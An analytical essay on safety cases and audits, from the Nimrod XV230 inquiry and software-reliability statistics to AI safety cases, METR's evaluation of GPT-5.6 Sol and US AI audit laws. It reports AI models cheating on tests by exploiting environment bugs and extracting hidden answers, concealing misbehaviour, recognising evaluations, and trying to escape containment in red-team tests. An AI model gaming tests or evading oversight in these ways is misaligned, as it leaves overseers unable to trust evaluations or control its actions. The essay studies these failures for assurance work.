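On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed into a compartment that contained a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before.

The executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team was the customer and carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

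BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had properly finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

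An auditor of controls who asked QinetiQ's staff what they had read, or compared the reports with the sign-off, would have discovered that the independent check had no substance and the work was unfinished. Looking only for signatures would not have revealed this, because the signatures were there. The project team also broke its own safety management plan. In these respects, Nimrod was a failure of process that proper process assurance could have exposed.

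The project team then went through the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". This assessment was wrong, but the error is harder for an auditor of controls to catch, because the hazard log now contained an assessment of the fire risk where there had been a gap. To see the error, someone had to think about the aircraft itself, where fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression system. The crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod best took no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

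Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People treated this record as a reason not to look hard at the design, although the dangerous features had been there for years and there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. Auditing standards similarly forbid financial auditors to infer that controls are good because the accounts contain no errors.

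The problem extended beyond one aircraft. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases tended to examine their process and not their substance. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* described a similar failure at a butcher's shop behind a food-poisoning outbreak. The butcher's hygiene plan made physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled, and the inspectors didn't notice.

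Haddon-Cave nevertheless regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety, and making them short enough to read. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. AI developers already write their own safety cases, so they should have the necessary knowledge. But like BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, a developer has an interest in declaring the work complete, so it needs an outside check more than the RAF would.

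The UK Military Aviation Authority's (MAA) manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. The manual's model lists hazard management, regulatory compliance and confidence in the safety case as separate facets, so a safety case author who has demonstrated compliance still has to deal with the hazards.

### Safety cases for AI models

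Researchers have begun to adapt this tradition to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the practice of older safety-critical industries to examine safety cases for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases were originally meant for predictable systems built to a specification, which AI systems are not. It offers reusable templates that classify claims, arguments and evidence, and says a safety case should state the baseline for judging risk.

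Templates should make cases easier to compare, and might stop authors from forgetting standard parts of the argument. They also renew a risk Haddon-Cave described, that safety cases will follow the same mechanical format and reach the conclusion the customer wants.

Companies' policies have often been vague about what evidence would be sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a version of Anthropic's policy that required the company to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. Anthropic had to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The assessment gave the policy only 10 per cent for evidence that its assurance processes would be enough, because the policy did not define those processes or specify how the company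 would gather evidence that they worked. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

One of the assessment's suggestions was to test safeguards on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. These tests would provide evidence about whether a process works, not just whether staff follow it. If a monitoring procedure catches 18 of 20 models with planted flaws, a safety case can cite that result alongside the record that staff carried out the monitoring. The result would be weaker evidence if the planted flaws didn't closely resemble real ones.

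In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training as well as release. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

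OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. In the scheme Hawkins and colleagues proposed, a claim that a safeguard contains the model belongs in the safety argument, and a record that staff followed an operational practice mostly belongs in the confidence argument. An investigation can contribute to both, because its finding about why a model misbehaved is product evidence and the fact that it took place is process evidence. The arguments are kept separate so that a developer doesn't list all three as equal reasons for thinking a training run is safe.

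The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented "the real versions" of them, though he wasn't sure they would be enough. The Nimrod safety case, which satisfied a regulation on paper, shows why he was right to specify real versions.

By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how the company tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

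An auditor could confirm from the records that each model was reviewed before it moved on. She would find the oversight above that review harder to test, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, so a decision that never reached the group would not necessarily be a deviation. The claim that the containment works is separate, and the escape attempts are the relevant evidence for it because they concern the product. This evidence covers only the routes that those models tried, and the next model in training may be better at finding others.

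## Why not test the outcome directly?

OpenAI's escape attempts test whether its containment holds, which is an outcome. An auditor could try to test everything this way. To find out whether a model is safe, the auditor could ignore the signatures and attack the model.

There is a strong case for testing outcomes directly. People care about what AI models do, and a signed review matters to them only as evidence of that. A developer can't pass an outcome test by adding a signature box to a form. Outcome tests also leave developers free to choose their methods. A government that wants safer cars can crash a few and measure the damage without telling engineers how to build the frame, and a manufacturer that invents a better frame gets credit for it. A rule that requires a particular review locks in even the parts of the review that don't work.

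### The rule of three

Suppose the hypothetical developer claims that its coding model does serious harm in fewer than one task in a million. The auditor runs n tasks and sees no harm. As with the sampled reviews, she sets the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05, where p is now the true rate of harm. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

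Under the *rule of three*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million, the auditor needs about three million tasks without a failure. If one task fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 4.7 million tasks in total, with no second failure.

Three million trials may be feasible for software. If each task takes a minute and she runs 1,000 copies of the model at once, she will finish in 50 hours. If each takes five hours, as a long programming job might, she will need about 20 months.

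The rule also requires independent trials. Suppose she writes 3,000 prompts by varying 30 templates, and all the prompts from the same template succeed or fail together. She then has only 30 independent trials, so her upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures could, in the worst case, produce seriously misplaced confidence.

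Testing outcomes also depends on graders recognising failures. If they miss half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate only doubles. But a clean result puts no limit on how often a particular kind of sabotage happens if the graders never recognise it.

### A million years on test

The classic argument against relying on such tests comes from aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is very little evidence for estimating a rate.

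Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

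Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program who watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a 10 per cent chance of another 9,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch for a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even the aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure during the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, so the requirement is not unreasonably strict.

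A good record with earlier products doesn't close the gap. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of observer should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that has released ten safe models, the observer would put the chance of failure with the eleventh at 1 in 12. Littlewood and Strigini thought combining such a record with a long test without failures would help, but not dramatically.

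Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become fast enough to run much longer tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the output could be trusted. They also objected to people citing their argument in defence of certification by compliance. In their view, good engineering practice is evidence that software may have no faults, but it is little direct evidence of whether the software fails once in a million or once in a billion uses. Such evidence does not help much with a large AI model, which nobody expects to be faultless, but it may help with simpler parts around the model, such as the code that blocks its access to the internet.

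### How much testing can a good process save?

*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines confidence in a process with the results of a test that found no failures. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor must give a probability to every possible failure rate, which is far more than she can justify. In the conservative version, she states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 per cent sure the system meets its engineering goal. She then works out the worst conclusion consistent with that statement and the test results.

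Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. The claim was that a car causes no more deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineering goal was a rate 100 times lower. Let p be the claimed rate, g the goal and θ the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the car meets the goal. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than the claim, because that car is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. To be 95 per cent sure of the claim, the assessor then needs about

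n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − g)

clean miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles whatever she believes. In the table, the mileages for 10 and 90 per cent are those of Zhao and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the formula. The last column assumes that the coding model's goal is one harmful task in 100 million.

| Confidence before testing that the system meets its goal | Fatality-free miles needed | Clean tasks needed for the coding model |
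|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| 95% | None | None |

Strong process evidence can therefore save three-quarters of the testing. But an assessor who starts out 95 per cent confident needs no test at all, so the method doesn't protect against overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long operation. Nobody has that history for AI safety reviews, so an auditor who starts at 90 per cent because the review files looked thorough has assumed most of her conclusion.

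No amount of failure-free testing will support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor hasn't said how likely the car is to be safer than that. A single failure can also greatly increase the testing required. After one death, an assessor with 90 per cent initial confidence would need 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for one who started with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. A death would be very unlikely if the car had met its goal, so it also casts doubt on the process evidence.

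*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) adds that the method is conservative only for a particular claim and model of how failures occur. The same assumption can be cautious for one claim and optimistic for another.

### Eleven hours or 270?

Deciding what counts as a failure is a problem AI evaluators face before any of these statistics apply. In June 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

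METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic test software. By cheating, it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
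|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. An outcome test therefore needs agreed criteria as much as a safety review does. METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model can do as instructed, but someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions might reasonably count a clever exploit as a success.

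METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR did not base it on an independent measurement of the outcome.

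### Why are AI models harder to test than cars?

Test miles on public roads are at least similar to the miles customers will drive, but AI evaluations are often much less like real use. METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so they are weak evidence of how a model would do on a month-long project. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific test settings. Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion gets past a safeguard, a test of three million random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

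Tests can also understate what a model can do, because evaluators need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its abilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, one fewer than it had agreed with OpenAI. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. Although a dangerous result after four days would be convincing, evaluators who found nothing dangerous might only have run out of time.

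Some models recognise tests. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. NPR quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as warning that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. More trials can't solve this, because if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, three million clean trials put a tight bound only on its behaviour in tests. Mallen is less pessimistic about current models. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when they game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

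Finally, developers change models and their tools after testing. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it relied partly on its earlier work on GPT-5. It judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350). Relying on earlier work is reasonable if the change is small, but a little doubt about that can require much more testing. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million clean miles before its maker updated it. An assessor who was certain that the new version was no worse would need no more miles. One who was 99 per cent sure would need another 19 million, and one who was 80 per cent sure would need 170 million, more than the original version needed from scratch.

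### A year without a disaster

A year of use without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that half of all developers are careless and run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, while the other half are careful and run a 1 per cent risk. After one year, 90 per cent of the careless developers and 99 per cent of the careful ones will have clean records. Careless developers will therefore make up about 48 per cent of those with clean records, down from 50 per cent at the start. After five years, they will still make up 38 per cent. A developer would need 299 clean years to show with 95 per cent confidence that its annual risk was below 1 per cent.

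The next year may also be more dangerous than the last, because more people will use the models. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion, a year without failure gives a 50 per cent chance of another if use stays the same, but only 25 per cent if use triples. This shows how little evidence a year without failure provides, though it isn't a forecast, because we know more about AI models than that observer does. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. As a fleet grows, its past safe driving supports confidence in a shorter period of future operation. The paper proposes limiting the fleet's growth to keep the risk within an agreed level.

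A regulator who judged developers only by results would often reward luck. In any one year, nine out of ten careless developers would look as good as the careful ones, and one careful developer in a hundred would look worse than most careless ones. Developers would notice that they could usually skip expensive safeguards and get the same result. Judging by outcomes works much better for frequent harms, such as workplace injuries, because luck tends to average out.

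### Which safety claims can an auditor test?

An auditor can directly test a claim about a defined system on a defined set of inputs. Suppose a developer uses a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and claims that it blocks at least 99 per cent of such requests in a stated collection. The auditor draws 3,000 of them at random and finds that 15 get through. That is 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, so the claim is well supported. The auditor can conclude this without knowing whether anyone signed a review of the classifier.

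She does need detailed records of its mistakes. A log that only counts errors does not distinguish blocking a harmless request, which is a nuisance, from letting an attack through, which could be a disaster. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied this problem for a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They found that records that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively.

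The auditor can't directly test the claim that nobody will use the model to cause a catastrophe in the next year, because she can't repeat the year, sample the attackers, or test versions that don't exist yet. She can test parts of the claim, such as the block rate or how quickly staff ban an abusive account, but someone still has to argue that those parts together are enough for safety.

Process evidence can help here because much of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, express the upper bound on the risk per use as

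c × L + (1 − c) × H

where L is the claimed risk, c is the confidence that the claim is true, and H is the highest plausible risk if it is false. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10 per cent have a risk of one in 100, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to about one in 1,000. Almost all of that comes from the 10 per cent. Making the claim for the good models 100 times stricter would hardly change the result, but halving the share of bad ones would halve the risk.

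A test of controls over the evaluations can raise c by showing that the evaluators tested the right version and reported every result. Like a confidence argument, such a test supports the safety claim but doesn't replace the evidence about the model. Effective monitoring can lower H, and a small first release limits how many times anyone runs the risk before problems appear. Experience alone builds confidence slowly. Bishop and colleagues show that an assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure that the risk is below one in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses to believe even a bound of one in 10,000.

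Regulators differ on whether process evidence is enough. Western civil aviation regulators accept it for software, through standards such as DO-178C. According to Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper, the UK's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach is a better model for AI, though it has usually been applied to systems that have less extreme reliability targets and are only one of several layers of protection.

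METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why outcome tests of AI models need process evidence as well. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that can reveal the model's intentions. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle whether it has, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

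## What do AI audit laws and proposals ask the auditor to conclude?

Outside evaluators such as METR see a developer's internal systems only if the developer gives them access. A law can force the developer to open its files, and it can also specify what the outsider must assess: whether staff followed the procedure, whether the procedure was adequate, or whether it achieved its objective. The two main American audit schemes of 2026, an Illinois law and an agreement at the White House, both focus on whether staff followed the procedure.

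### Illinois and "substantial" compliance

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audits start in 2028. They apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed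 things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards for models that might cross them, review of those safeguards before release, and security for unreleased models. The developer decides what to write on each topic and must then comply with what it wrote.

Every year, an independent auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor also describes any material deviations, recommends ways to improve compliance, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given the senior staff in charge enough power to do the job. The Senate's wording seems to have become law unchanged, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment before the House passed the bill 110–0.

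The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially complied" or "material deviation". If two of 25 releases had no safety review, one auditor might report a material deviation and another might report substantial compliance with two lapses.

Illinois SB 315 limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. Law firms generally describe the audit as covering the whole law, as do Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and the article by Levi and colleagues. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor has no express duty to check that the reports reached the state on time. She would probably still look at how the developer responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

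### Could a developer pass with a weak framework?

Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework treats a coding model as dangerous only if the model completes 80 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The framework requires evaluators to make one attempt at each task and a vice-president to review the results before release. The next model completes 45 per cent of the tasks, the vice-president reviews the results, and the developer releases the model. The framework covers all ten topics, and staff followed it exactly. On the plain wording of the law, the auditor should report substantial compliance, even if she thinks the threshold is absurd.

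She might try to object through the assessment of internal controls, because a full test of a control includes its design. But whether a control is well designed depends on its objective, and here the objective seems to be compliance. For example, the auditor's recommendations are supposed to improve the "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". A vice-president who reliably applies the 80 per cent threshold meets that objective.

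The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices. If a respected standard set the threshold at 20 per cent, a framework that ignored it would be harder to defend. Without such a standard, the auditor has little to compare the framework with. She also has little to judge the required review of the "adequacy of mitigations" against. She could object if the developer had no such review, but the developer chooses what counts as adequate.

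The audited section also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could, less obviously, lead the auditor to judge outcomes. Suppose the developer announces that its model poses no serious cyber risk. To decide whether that is false, the auditor would have to consider what the model can do. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so she might instead have to decide whether one attempt per task is a reasonable basis for the statement, which is close to deciding whether the evaluation was adequate. But a careful developer could avoid both questions by publishing the score and the threshold without saying how dangerous the model is.

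Another clause gives some support to a broader reading of the audit. Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead if that law requires independent audits of their "assessment of catastrophic risks" and their incident reporting. Legislators may therefore have expected the Illinois auditor to examine the risk assessments themselves, but the clause is weak evidence that the auditor can reject a threshold.

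So a developer with a weak framework could probably pass the audit. It couldn't hide the weakness completely, because it has to publish the framework, and outside experts can criticise what it publishes. But it can redact trade secrets and security details, and most readers of the audit report will not compare the 80 per cent figure with anything.

The law may discourage strict frameworks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that promises 300 attempts at every task and makes only 200 has broken its framework, even though it tested more than a developer that kept a promise to make one attempt. The first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's revenue, so it is unlikely to deter much, but a public report listing material deviations might. A developer can also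 raise an inconvenient threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must give the Illinois auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can't make her fee depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor has no express right to test a model, whereas a notified body under the EU AI Act can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Her report must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so readers can tell whether she did more than read the files, unless the developer redacts that part.

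### What does "operating as intended" mean?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
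2. An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The phrase in the third layer is very close to the PCAOB's definition of operating effectiveness, which is that a control is working as designed. There is no matching phrase for design effectiveness, meaning that the control would meet its objective.

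Suppose a developer tests its AI agents in a closed environment with a filter that blocks a list of internet addresses. For a year the filter blocks every listed address, but an agent reaches the internet through a service that nobody thought to list. The filter operated "as intended" if the phrase refers to its design, but not if it refers to its purpose, which was to keep the agent off the internet. The purpose reading fits the first layer better, since the companies promise there to *ensure* that models do not access systems in unintended ways. The design reading is easier to audit, and a company would naturally prefer it.

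Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should make people more confident that every lab's technology "will work as intended". The external auditor, however, reports on whether the *controls* work as intended. A reader could easily confuse the two claims.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and does not require publication of the results. The public may therefore have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they would be writing the criteria for their own audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor.

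The White House said the companies had agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have a board committee review compliance with the Accord by the same date.

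An auditor told to "monitor model safety" has a much bigger job than one who assesses whether controls operate as intended. If the White House means the phrase literally, the auditor has to form a view about the models. The timetable suggests that it does not, or at least that nobody has settled the question, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have even minimum standards. An auditor hired that early should insist on agreed criteria before promising any conclusion.

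### What Congress has proposed

The federal bill closest to the Illinois law is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, undergo annual independent audits, and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. If the auditor must compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, as in Illinois, a weak framework would present the same problem.

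The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits, so a state might be unable to require auditors to reach a more ambitious conclusion, such as whether a threshold is adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would preserve more protective state laws, though she had not released the full text. The rewrite would probably let states require such a conclusion.

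At a panel on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected to proposed federal legislation that would limit state rules for three years (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that companies need one consistent national approach. Both have a point. Fifty incompatible audits would be wasteful, but a single weak one would leave the harder questions unexamined.

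The FRONTIER Act has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

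A second bill, the American AI Security Act, would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to provide the models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

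This is a substantive procedure, since the NSA would examine the model whether or not the developer had followed its own policy. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If these are calendar days, the first period includes about 21 working days, compared with the four that SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The review would also provide little evidence about what happens after release, such as how well the developer monitors misuse.

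Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That may be true of testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The argument is weaker against private auditors of ordinary controls, who mainly need access to the developer's records.

### Paying a private verifier to meet a public target

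In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each regulated company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients did not achieve those outcomes.

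For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum number of deaths per 100 million miles. One private regulator might require a particular set of road tests, while another might put monitoring software in every car. The government would not need to know which method is better, because it could count the deaths. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar scheme for AI under the name "independent verification organizations".

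State Senator Jerry McNerney put this into a California bill, SB 813. In its 2025 form, the attorney general would designate private bodies after examining their plans for reducing risk, and those bodies would certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. Someone other than the developer would therefore judge adequacy, with the attorney general assessing the certifier's plan and the certifier assessing the developer against it. That is an important improvement on Illinois, though victims of a wrongly certified model could find it harder to win compensation.

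A second California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This could help remove bad auditors, but the bill doesn't specify what auditors should conclude.

Licensing by outcome works best where outcomes are frequent enough to count. In the earlier calculation, one developer needed 299 years without a catastrophe to show that its annual risk was below 1 per cent. A verifier that pooled five similar clients would need about 60 years, which is still far too long for a government deciding whether to renew a licence. For rare harms, the government would have to set targets for something it can measure sooner, such as how many attacks a safeguard blocks, and somebody would then have to argue that meeting those targets makes a catastrophe unlikely.

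### How much can the auditor take on trust?

An auditor can answer the right question and still rely too heavily on what the developer tells her. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues address this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), which proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They want auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards.

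- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system with limited access, much like the outside testing that developers already arrange.
- **Level 2** adds deeper access to internal information and looks further into how the company works. Brundage and colleagues see it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** gives higher assurance and leaves less for the auditor to take on trust.
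- **Level 4** means continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception, strong enough to support an international treaty.

Suppose the developer claims that its monitoring catches 90 per cent of attempts to misuse the coding model. At level 1, the auditor might send some test requests and count how many the monitoring catches. At level 2, she might also read the logs and interview the staff who handle alerts. By level 4, she would need evidence that nobody could have altered the logs or switched on better monitoring for her visit.

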